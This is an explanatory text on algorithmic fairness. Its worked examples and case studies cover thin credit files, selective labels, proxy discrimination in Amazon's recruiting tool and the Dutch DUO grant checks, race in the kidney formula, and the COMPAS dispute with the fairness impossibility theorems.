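Even when a tool has a record for everyone, it can have less information about some people than others. A lender has more evidence about someone who has held a mortgage and several credit cards for twenty years than about someone with one card and two years of payments, whose record lenders call a thin file.

Suppose two groups each have 800 reliable applicants, who each have a 5% chance of default, and 200 risky ones, who each have a 30% chance. The lender accepts anyone whose predicted risk is below 8%. In the group with thick files, the score separates the two types perfectly, so the lender accepts all 800 reliable applicants.

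In the group with thin files, 200 of the reliable applicants have records that look doubtful, and 50 of the risky ones have records that look clean. The 650 people with clean-looking records have an average risk of 6.9%, so the lender accepts them. The 350 with doubtful-looking records have an average risk of 15.7%, so the lender refuses them all. Those refused include 200 people who are as reliable as those it accepted in the other group.

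The formula does not penalise the second group. The score is calibrated, which means that a predicted risk of 6.9% or 15.7% is correct on average for the people who receive it. The harm comes from averaging reliable people with risky ones because the lender cannot tell them apart. This noise does the most harm when the lender sets a strict cut-off. With a more generous cut-off of 20%, the same noise would help the group with thin files, because the lender would accept everyone in it but still refuse the risky applicants with thick files.

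In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson measured this effect in American mortgage lending. They found that credit scores predicted default between 5% and 10% less accurately for low-income and minority borrowers than for others. Most of the noise came from the limited information in the credit files, and little from how the scoring model used it. In their simulation of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone cut the gap in approval rates by about half. The rest must have other causes, such as differences in income or existing debt.

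### Outcomes that depend on an earlier decision

In the credit example, the lender knew how each type of borrower would behave, but an organisation often sees outcomes only for people it has already chosen. Researchers call these outcomes selective labels. People may be chosen for something unwelcome, such as a tax audit, or for something they want, such as a loan or a place at medical school.

Suppose two groups each make 1,000 benefit claims and commit fraud at the same rate. Investigators check a random 40% of claims in Group A and a random 10% in Group B, and they recognise every fraudulent claim they check.

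| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 50 | 50 |
| Claims investigated | 400 | 100 |
| Frauds on record | 20 | 5 |
| Recorded frauds as a share of all claims | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Recorded frauds as a share of investigated claims | 5.0% | 5.0% |

If a designer treats every uninvestigated claim as honest, the model's training data will show a fourfold difference that does not exist. If investigators then use the model to choose which claims to check next, their findings can reproduce that difference.

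Dividing by the number of investigations gives the right answer here only because the investigators chose claims at random. Suppose instead that they checked the 100 most suspicious claims in Group B and found 15 frauds. The fraud rate among investigated claims would be 15% in Group B and 5% in Group A, so Group B would look three times as dishonest even though the true rates are equal. Analysts can adjust for this if the investigators chose claims by something in the records, such as payment size, and checked at least some claims of every size, but they cannot adjust reliably if the investigators followed hunches they didn't record.

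Rotterdam's welfare model learned from people the city had already investigated, so it could have misjudged those the city had not. A lender that has refused nearly everyone from one district has the same problem. It has few repayment records that could reveal its mistake, and the few applicants it accepted were probably unusual.

### Fingerprints at the ration shop

Sometimes the gap appears only when an organisation introduces a new check. India's public distribution system sells subsidised grain through local ration shops. To stop dealers and impostors from claiming other people's grain, the government now requires customers at many of these shops to scan a fingerprint. A machine compares it with the print stored under the customer's Aadhaar number, a national identity number. But years of manual labour wear down the ridges of the fingertips, so the machine may fail to recognise people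 who are entitled to the grain and who could collect it under the old system whatever the condition of their hands.

The Indian government's *Economic Survey 2016–17* cited estimates that authentication failed 49% of the time in the state of Jharkhand and 37% in Rajasthan, but only 6% in Gujarat. These figures do not measure how many households went without food, because a customer may succeed on a later attempt or send a relative. Worn skin was also not the only cause of failure, since the machines need a working network connection.

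Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar provided stronger evidence in 2020 with a randomised trial in Jharkhand, in a programme with 15 million beneficiaries. Requiring authentication did not by itself reduce the diversion of grain, but it cut benefits by 10% for people who had not previously registered an identity number. Paperwork, as well as fingerprint checks, could therefore exclude people. When the state later used the machines' transaction data to decide how much grain to send to each shop, diversion fell sharply, but genuine beneficiaries also received less.

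*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) lists Aadhaar exclusion among real-world failures of data quality. Ration shops need another way to identify people whose fingerprints are worn, such as an iris scan or a code sent by phone, because taking more prints from them will not help much. Dealers also need to be able to hand over the grain and record the exception when every machine fails.

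### What more data can repair

More data helps most when a group is missing from the training examples. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists under-representation in training photographs as a possible cause of unequal false positive rates. NIST's 2019 results support this explanation, because some algorithms developed in Asia did not show the usual gap between Asian and White faces. Presumably their developers had trained them on more Asian faces.

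Better training photographs will not fix every error in face recognition. Software misses more correct matches when a photographer underexposes dark skin or fails to adjust the camera for a very tall or short person, and fixing that requires better photography. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes a consensus that accuracy is lower for women, and cites work by Albiero and colleagues on the causes, which include hairstyles, make-up and face shape. A larger training set cannot reveal the parts of a face that hair covers.

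To judge applicants with thin credit files, lenders need other kinds of information about each applicant. Adding another million thin files would refine the formula, but each applicant would remain just as hard to judge. Records of rent or utility payments might help, although they could also add missed payments to the files of people who had fallen behind.

Over-recording is harder to fix by collecting more data. Allegheny County could in theory make its data more balanced by adding records from private clinics and therapists, but it would then be watching even more families, and some parents might avoid treatment. The county could instead drop some public records, or ignore them after a few years, and measure the loss in accuracy. The ACLU's findings suggest that the loss might be small.

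When labels are selective, another ten years of ordinary records may only make a false pattern look more certain. The organisation needs outcomes for people it would normally have passed over. The American tax agency gets them by auditing some taxpayers at random. Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty, though. Five frauds in 100 random checks are consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 11%. A lender can accept a random share of applicants just below its cut-off and see who repays, at the cost of some defaults. A child-protection agency cannot ethically ignore serious reports at random, so it has to use other sources, such as hospital records, to learn what happened to the children it chose not to investigate.

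## Checking the inputs and the effect of removing protected characteristics

Organisations accused of bias often reply that their tool does not use race or sex as an input. Researchers call leaving out such characteristics "fairness through blindness". It prevents a tool from applying a different rule to a recorded group, but other inputs can carry much of the same information, and in some cases leaving out the characteristic makes the tool less fair.

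### How a district can stand in for a group

Suppose 80% of Group A and 20% of Group B live in district X. A tool that isn't given applicants' group membership rejects 30% of applicants from district X and 10% of applicants from elsewhere. It therefore rejects 26% of Group A (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%) and 14% of Group B (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10%).

A model can learn to penalise people for living in a district that has no effect on default. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 20% of Group A and 10% of Group B default on loans wherever they live. If four in five residents of district X belong to Group A, and one in five elsewhere, the default rate is 18% in X and 12% elsewhere. A model that isn't given people's group will learn to treat living in X as a risk.

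An examiner who has group records can test whether a district is only a proxy for group membership by comparing the outcomes of people inside and outside the district within each group. If the difference disappears, the district is only a proxy. If it remains, the district carries other information, such as the closure of a local employer, and dropping it will make the tool less accurate.

Several weak proxies can combine into a strong one. In this example, a resident of district X has an 80% chance of belonging to Group A. Suppose that 80% of Group A and 20% of Group B attended a certain type of school, and that schooling and district are unrelated within each group. A resident of the district who attended such a school then has a 94% chance of belonging to Group A (0.64 ÷ 0.68).

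Sometimes using one ordinary fact about a person is enough to discriminate indirectly. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* cites a 2012 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice found that a Spanish pension rule did so because it treated part-time workers differently, and more than 80% of part-time workers in Spain were women. Credit history raises a similar concern in tenant screening, including in the scores sold by the American company SafeRent.

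### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon tried to remove proxies one at a time. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon's team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men.

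By 2015 Amazon had realised that the models did not rate applicants for technical jobs neutrally. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They gave little weight to skills most applicants shared, such as programming, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

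Engineers edited the programs to ignore the terms they had found, but Dastin's sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways. Nobody reading through a list of 50,000 terms would have picked out the verb "executed" as a sign of an applicant's sex, for example, and a combination of terms that are harmless on their own would be even harder to spot. Comparing the scores of similarly qualified men and women after each edit would have been more reassuring, but Dastin reports no such test.

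Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs. According to the sources, recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had seen its recommendations. The story is based on five anonymous sources and gives no figure for how much lower women scored. It is good evidence of how a model finds proxies, but it cannot show how many women missed out on a job because of the tool.

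### Three inputs for student grants

Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, scored these students to find those who had registered at another address but still lived at home. Its formula had only three inputs and involved no machine learning. Students scored higher if they were younger, were registered close to their parents or were in vocational education. The formula weighted a student's points by type of education, with the lowest weight, 0.8, for university students and 1.2 for those in the lower vocational levels.

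Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* found that DUO never scientifically validated the criteria and that the designers had relied on their "experiences" and "common sense". Their assumptions sound reasonable, because an 18-year-old registered two streets from their parents' home may well still live with them. The formula included no information about origin, unlike the Dutch childcare benefits system, which used nationality as a risk factor.

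Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) measured the effect using group figures from Statistics Netherlands. In 2014, students with a non-European migration background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be rated high risk. (The term covers students born outside Europe and those with a parent born there.)

Education and distance caused the gap. Amnesty International notes that students with a non-European background made up 22% of all recipients, but 63% of those in the lower vocational levels and 13% of those at university. The children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents also tend to live closer to their parents. Age narrowed the gap, because students with a non-European background tended to be older and the formula treated older students as less risky. Removing age alone would probably have widened the gap.

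DUO's staff then chose whom to visit, and the gap grew. Students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be picked for a home visit. Even among students the formula rated high risk, they were 5.5 times as likely. Staff gave priority to students who were registered with relatives or whose homes had many residents for their size, and they skipped student housing. These criteria probably act as proxies too. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials, but did not investigate how the gap arose at this stage.

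The strongest evidence in DUO's favour is that staff recorded misuse in 38.9% of its targeted checks in 2014, compared with 3.6% in a random sample that year. Amnesty International objects that most of the people DUO checked had still done nothing wrong. It adds that some findings were probably mistaken, because DUO only had to show that a student plausibly lived elsewhere. The comparison also cannot show how much the formula contributed, because staff also helped select whom to check.

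It is also unclear from the figures whether misuse differed by origin. Students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be picked, but only 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found nothing. Visits to them must therefore have ended in a finding of misuse more often. That could reflect real misuse, the way staff chose cases or the low standard of proof. Algorithm Audit concluded that the random sample was too small to settle the question.

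### A second audit without data on origin

Many auditors cannot obtain figures on ethnic origin, so in 2025 a team that included Algorithm Audit's researchers tested whether they could have found the problem without those figures. Their software starts with all students in one cluster. It repeatedly splits the cluster in which the high-risk label varies most, until further splits would make the clusters too small. The researchers kept back 20% of the data to check that the differences between clusters were not due to chance.

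The software divided 214,599 students into three clusters. The formula had rated 3% of students in the first cluster as high risk, 19% in the second and 50% in the third. Students in the third cluster were more often in vocational education, lived closer to their parents, and were more often aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. The researchers then used the official statistics to estimate that 41% of students in the third cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% in the other two.

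This result is weaker than it looks. The software grouped students by the same three inputs that determined their scores, so it was bound to find that vocational students who lived near their parents scored high, which anyone could have read from the formula. Only the figures on origin connected the cluster to a protected group. The method is more useful for a complicated model that nobody can read, where it can help an auditor decide which people to investigate first. The researchers say that the method cannot establish unlawful discrimination without human judgement.

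### How the Dutch state responded

The education minister stopped the risk-based selection in June 2023, after journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whose lawyers had challenged DUO's decisions had a migration background. The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. That November it decided to reverse every fine and repayment order that resulted from the risk-based checks. It set aside €61 million for about 10,000 people, according to Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks*.

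In April 2026 the state also accepted liability for damages. The education minister's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van OCW, 2026), offers €2,000 plus interest to each student whom DUO penalised and €500 to each student it only visited. The scheme will cost about €80 million, roughly half of it for administration, and should finish in 2030. In a parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid Boomsma*, Boomsma (2026) objected that the money would also reward people who had committed fraud. The minister had already accepted that consequence, because DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully in every case.

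DUO has selected students at random since June 2023. Random selection treats every group alike, but at the old sample rates DUO would need about 26 visits to find one case of misuse, compared with fewer than three under the risk-based system. According to Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026), DUO has also tried asking randomly chosen students to send proof of address, such as a rental contract. Many students complied, and the ministry will make these checks permanent. These requests are much less intrusive than home visits, so it matters less that most of the students who receive them have done nothing wrong.

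The ministry is nevertheless exploring a new risk model, but says it doesn't have enough clean data to validate one. The old checks have selective labels, while random checks produce few cases of misuse to learn from. Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026) reported that a state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government in June 2026 to stop all data-driven profiling in public services. The commission warned that sorting people by postcode, education or income can easily introduce a forbidden distinction.

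### Mortgage models that never saw race

A model can also change outcomes by race without doing much to reconstruct race. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of predicting default on American mortgages. The traditional method, logistic regression, combines inputs such as income, credit score and loan size in a fairly rigid formula. A random forest averages many decision trees and can detect more complicated patterns. The random forest predicted default better, with an R² (the share of variation in default that a model explains) 14.3% higher than that of logistic regression.

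Neither model used race. The team's VoxEU column, based on about 10 million loans made between 2009 and 2013, reports that switching to the random forest lowered the predicted risk for about 65% of White non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers, but only about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

Two explanations are possible. The flexible model may have inferred borrowers' race from combinations of other inputs, which the researchers call triangulation, or it may have drawn finer distinctions that had nothing to do with race as such. Suppose the older model gives everyone in an income band a 4% risk, and the newer one splits them into groups with 2% and 6% risks. If Black borrowers more often have the combination of debt and savings that leads to default, a larger share of them will move to 6%, even though a White borrower with the same finances would move there too.

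To separate the explanations, the researchers first added race to the traditional model and measured how much its predictions improved. They then kept race in and switched to the flexible method. If the flexible model's advantage had come from inferring race, adding race to the traditional model should have accounted for most of the improvement. It accounted for less than 10% in the 2018 version of the study and no more than 30% in a later draft.

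Most of the improvement therefore came from flexibility. However, the test divides up the gain in accuracy, which is not quite the same as the racial gap, and its result depends partly on which step comes first. Even so, the result suggests that a regulator who removed every trace of race from the inputs would have left much of the unequal effect.

It is also unclear whether Black and Hispanic borrowers would lose overall. When the researchers simulated lenders' decisions, the new technology made interest rates more unequal among people who got a mortgage, but it helped disadvantaged groups get approved for one.

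### When knowing someone's sex makes a score fairer

Women are less likely to reoffend than men with similar criminal records, so a score that ignores sex will tend to overstate women's risk. Suppose that, among defendants with a certain record, 40% of men and 25% of women reoffend, and that 80% of these defendants are men. A score that ignores sex gives all of them a risk of 37% (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 25%). A court that detains people above 30% will detain all the women in this group, although their actual risk is below the cut-off.

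The American COMPAS score shows this pattern. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies et al., 2023) found that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A judge who reads a seven the same way for everyone will treat women too harshly. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed courts to consider COMPAS scores that took sex into account, reasoning that including sex made the scores more accurate.

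Critics answer that a man cannot change his sex and should not stay in jail because of what other men do. But every input in a risk score is used to predict a person's behavior from how similar people behaved, and some other inputs, such as age at first arrest, cannot be changed either. It is harder to explain why the same argument would not justify using race. The best answer is that the score predicts re-arrest, and racial differences in re-arrest partly reflect where police patrol, so adding race would build that distortion into the score. Men may also face closer police attention than women, but few researchers think this explains most of the difference in violent crime.

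### Race in the kidney formula

Medical researchers have tested what happens when a formula stops using race. Doctors use age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A widely used American formula from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. In the underlying studies, Black participants had better kidney function on average than others with the same creatinine level. Researchers often attributed this to greater muscle mass, but the evidence for that explanation was weak.

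The multiplier made Black patients' kidneys look healthier. Patients in the United States can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20 or below. A patient with an estimate of 18 would qualify, but if the patient was Black, the multiplier raised the estimate to 20.9, which was too high to qualify.

Inker and colleagues published a replacement in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. They compared several formulas with direct measurements of kidney function. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size.

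| Formula using creatinine | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula with the race multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 formula without the multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 formula, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the multiplier without refitting the formula produced the largest error for Black patients. Refitting spread the error across all patients, but the difference between the groups was still more than twice as large as under the old formula (7.5 versus 3.2).

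The old formula's accuracy was therefore more equal across the groups, but the direction of an error matters as well as its size. Overestimating kidney function can delay a referral or a transplant, and Black Americans already suffer kidney failure at much higher rates. Underestimating it brings treatment forward, but can also lead doctors to reduce a drug dose unnecessarily or turn away a healthy kidney donor.

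American transplant authorities banned race-based estimates of kidney function in 2022. From January 2023 they required hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost. By March 2024 more than 14,300 patients had gained an average of two years of credited waiting time, the Associated Press reported. The change corrected the order of the waiting list but added no kidneys, so other patients had to wait longer.

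Adding a second blood test works better than either formula. It measures cystatin C, a protein whose level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. Inker and colleagues found that a formula using both substances, without race, was more accurate than the new creatinine formula and had smaller differences between groups. Race had been a crude substitute for something doctors could measure more directly with this second test.

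### When to hide a characteristic

Hiding a characteristic helps most when the person or model making the decision would otherwise misuse it. Removing names from applications, for example, prevents a recruiter from reacting to them. A model trained on a prejudiced panel's decisions can copy the prejudice more exactly if its inputs include each applicant's race. Removing race and its strongest proxies makes the copy less exact, although it is better to train the model to predict something other than the panel's decisions.

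Hiding a protected characteristic does harm when the target is reasonably sound and the other inputs mean different things for different groups, as criminal records do for men and women. Hiding information can also backfire if decision makers start to guess what it would have shown. Agan and Starr (2018) studied laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. They sent out about 15,000 fictitious applications before and after such laws took effect in New Jersey and New York City. Among employers that had to remove the question, White applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more afterwards. Employers apparently assumed that Black applicants were more likely to have a record. The lecture slides *Economics, Discrimination and Inequality* point out that applicants with a record received more callbacks, so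 the policy helped some of the people it was meant for.

Anyone checking a tool for bias needs to know which group each person belongs to, even if the tool doesn't use that information. Inferring it is a poor substitute for recording it. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, studied a method that American regulators use to infer race from surnames and addresses when they check small-business lending. The method's errors made the measured racial gaps in loan approval 43% too small, so a true gap of 10 percentage points would look like 5.7. European privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, but the EU's AI Act allows some use of it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An organisation can keep such data in a separate file that neither the tool nor the staff who decide cases can access.

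With that file, an examiner can try to predict group membership from the tool's inputs, to measure how much the proxies reveal together. The examiner can then remove each suspect input in turn, refit the tool, and compare the loss of accuracy with the change in the gap between groups. A version that includes the protected characteristic is also worth fitting, to see whether it corrects errors that hurt the disadvantaged group. DUO did not receive the figures on students' origins until May 2024, twelve years after it began scoring students.

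## Measuring gaps between groups and why the measures conflict

An examiner who knows each person's group can compare the groups with simple arithmetic, but deciding what to compare is harder. A tool can look fair by one measure and unfair by another. When base rates differ, meaning the predicted outcome is more common in one group than another, no redesign short of perfect prediction can make every measure equal across the groups.

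### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest comparison uses only selection rates. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that fairness researchers now use the ratio well beyond employment.

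Suppose an employer interviews 18 of 60 women (30%) and 40 of 100 men (40%). The impact ratio is 0.75 (30 ÷ 40), which fails the four-fifths rule, but interviewing two more women would have raised it to 0.83, enough to pass. Even if women and men had the same underlying chance of an interview, groups this small would show a gap of ten percentage points or more about one time in five. With 180 of 600 women and 400 of 1,000 men, the ratio is again 0.75, but chance would produce such a gap less than one time in 10,000. An examiner therefore needs a significance test as well as the ratio.

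The ratio also depends on which outcome the examiner counts. A lender that approves 99% of one group and 96% of another has an impact ratio of 0.97 for approvals, but it rejects the second group four times as often as the first.

Selection rates have a practical advantage because, as *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) points out, comparing them requires no reliable record of who really had the outcome. For the same reason, they cannot show whether the tool selected the right people.

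### Measures that use outcomes

Three other measures compare the tool's output with what happened afterwards. Equal error rates means that the false positive rate and the false negative rate are each the same in every group, so an honest claimant runs the same risk of a wrong flag whichever group they belong to. Equal precision, also called predictive parity, means that flags are correct equally often in every group. Calibration is a similar measure for scores, and means that people with the same score, such as seven, have the same chance of the outcome in every group.

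A calibrated score can still have unequal precision across groups. If a court flags everyone who scores five or more, and most flagged people in one group score nine or ten while most in another score five or six, the flags will be correct more often for the first group.

### The COMPAS dispute

These distinctions became famous in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica accused the COMPAS risk score of bias against Black defendants. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters used a public records request to get the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida. They kept only the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county used COMPAS mainly to help decide whom to release before trial.

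The reporters matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, and took their race from the sheriff's records. They counted a person as reoffending if police arrested and booked them for a new offence within two years, not counting traffic tickets or missed court dates. COMPAS scores run from one to ten, and its maker, Northpointe, labels scores of one to four "low". ProPublica treated everyone who scored five or higher as flagged. The table shows the results, calculated from ProPublica's counts.

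| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (re-arrested within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged (medium or high score) | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| Re-arrested among those rated low | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica based its case on the error rates. Among people who were not re-arrested, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as White defendants. Among those who were re-arrested, it had given White defendants a low score far more often than Black defendants.

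Northpointe's researchers, Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, replied that these were the wrong measures. They argued that the tool should be judged by how often its ratings turn out to be correct, and that this was about the same for both races. ProPublica's own table largely supports them. If anything, the small differences in it point away from bias against Black defendants, who were re-arrested slightly more often than White defendants with the same rating. Another group of critics, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, found that the scores were calibrated within each race.

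ProPublica measured what share of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged by the tool, while Northpointe measured what share of the people flagged went on to reoffend. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about the first figure, but a judge knows only the score, not whether the defendant will reoffend, and so can use only the second.

Some critics also thought that ProPublica's cut-off was too low and that only scores above seven should count as flags. But when ProPublica counted only "high" scores, the gap grew, and Black defendants were three times as likely as White defendants to be wrongly flagged. ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than White defendants of similar age, sex, criminal record and later conduct. That finding is weaker evidence of bias because the adjustment used only three age bands, so age differences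 within a band could explain some of the remaining gap.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in ProPublica's data. ProPublica had kept people with less than two years of follow-up if they had been re-arrested but dropped them if they had not. The mistake made the base rates and precision too high in both groups. It had little effect on the false positive rate, which uses only people who were not re-arrested, or on the false negative rate, which uses only people who were.

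### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sets of findings follow from one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV is precision, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The equation follows from the definitions of these terms, so it holds for any tool. Multiplying the base rate by (1 − FNR) gives the share of the group that the tool correctly flags. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of wrong flags per correct flag, gives the share that it wrongly flags. Dividing by 1 − p, the share without the outcome, gives the false positive rate.

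Take two groups of 1,000 people and a tool that has 75% precision and catches 60% of true cases in both.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags (60% of them) | 300 | 120 |
| Wrong flags (one for every three correct) | 100 | 40 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The false positive rate is four times as high in the first group, although the tool is equally precise in both groups and finds the same share of true cases in each. The first group has more true cases, so it also has more wrong flags, and the false positive rate divides those flags by a smaller number of people who are not true cases.

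The same arithmetic applies to COMPAS. If its precision and false negative rate had been the same for White defendants as they were for Black defendants, its false positive rate for White defendants would have been about 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. Different base rates alone can therefore produce most of the gap that ProPublica reported.

Chouldechova considers what a designer could give up instead. The designer could keep precision equal and equalise the false positive rates. For COMPAS, this would mean raising the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to around 70%, so the tool would miss most Black defendants who go on to be re-arrested. She thinks it may be preferable in some cases to let precision differ, for example by using a different cut-off for each group.

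She also shows that the gap in error rates can become a gap in punishment, even when the tool is equally precise for both groups. If a court jailed flagged defendants for 12 months and released the rest, then at ProPublica's error rates, Black defendants who would not have been re-arrested would serve an average of 5.4 months (45% of 12), and their White counterparts 2.8.

### The theorem for scores

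Chouldechova's equation concerns yes-or-no flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They set out three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** among people in each group who receive a score of, say, 30%, 30% have the outcome.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
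- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Calibrated scores average to the base rate in each group, so in a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 50%, they add up to 500. If the 500 people who reoffend have an average score of 70%, they account for 350, which leaves 150 for the other 500 people, an average of 30%. In a second group of 1,000 with a base rate of 20%, the scores add up to 200. If the 200 people who reoffend also average 70%, they account for 140, which leaves 60 for the other 800, an average of 7.5%. The gap between 30% and 7.5% disappears if the base rates are equal, or if everyone who reoffends scores 100%, which leaves nothing for anyone else.

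The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to judges who estimate risk without a computer. A court that drops COMPAS because of its unequal error rates and asks people for the estimates instead will face the same problem.

Equal selection rates conflict with the other measures too. Suppose that in both groups, a tool catches 60% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It will flag 32.5% of a group with a base rate of 50%, but 16% of a group with a base rate of 20%. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that when base rates differ, a tool can satisfy at most one of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration.

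The measures can be applied at different stages, but this doesn't remove the conflict in the final decision. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes work by Reich and Vijaykumar in which a calibrated score feeds into a later decision with equal error rates. This can be useful when different people produce the score and make the decision. Chouldechova's equation still applies to the final decision, so the decision's precision will differ between the groups.

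### How close to equal a tool can get

Few organisations need exact equality. To see what happens if a gap of a few percentage points is acceptable, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the arithmetically possible combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision, in steps of one percentage point. When they raised the permitted gap from zero to ten points, the number of combinations rose from 3,640 to 199,314. With a gap of five points, they found many possible combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

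This does not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved that near-equality requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Their theorem doesn't specify how close to equal or perfect these must be, and Bell and colleagues show that the requirement can be fairly loose.

Re-arrest rates for Black and White defendants in the COMPAS data differ by 12 points, but Chouldechova's equation still allows a version of the tool in which every gap is five points or less. For example, precision could be 65% for Black defendants and 60% for White defendants, with 50% and 55% of those who are re-arrested caught, and false positive rates of 28.5% and 23.8%. ProPublica found a 21-point gap in false positive rates. The rates in this example are not far from what COMPAS achieved, but reaching them would mean setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants and missing more of those who are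 re-arrested.

Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for a set of people whom a tool could select while keeping all three measures nearly equal between groups. In a Taiwanese loan dataset, where base rates for men and women differed by 3.3 points, they found such a set no matter how many people the tool had to select. They found none when they compared rural and urban students on a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% and 9%. For diabetes among Bangladeshi patients, where the base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, they found such sets only when the tool selected 5% to 10% of patients.

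These results are more optimistic than they look, for two reasons. First, the search used the real outcomes to pick people, which no tool can do in advance, so it proves that a suitable selection exists but not that a model could find it from the inputs. Second, a permitted gap in percentage points is lenient when rates are low. False positive rates of 6% and 2% are four points apart, but the first group's risk of a false positive is three times as high.

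Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, come closer to a practical method. They adjust a model's output to make selection rates, error rates and precision all as close to equal across groups as possible at the same time, and report little loss of performance in their experiments. A designer should therefore check how much the measures conflict in the data at hand before giving up on one.

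### The same cut-off with different error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that unequal error rates are often not a sign of unfairness, so there is little reason to equalise them. In their view, a fair tool estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible and applies the same cut-off to everyone.

This can produce very different error rates. In a hypothetical court, every defendant has either a 10% or a 40% risk of reoffending. The court knows each defendant's risk and detains everyone above 30%.

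| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 10% risk | 500 | 800 |
| People with a 40% risk, all detained | 500 | 200 |
| Detained people who would not reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| All people who would not reoffend | 750 | 840 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 14% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 50% |

The court treats any two people with the same risk alike, yet the table shows the pattern ProPublica found. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Discrimination means applying a different standard to people near the cut-off (the margin), but an error rate averages over everyone, including people far from it. A high false positive rate may mean that a group faces a stricter standard, or merely that more of its members are high-risk.

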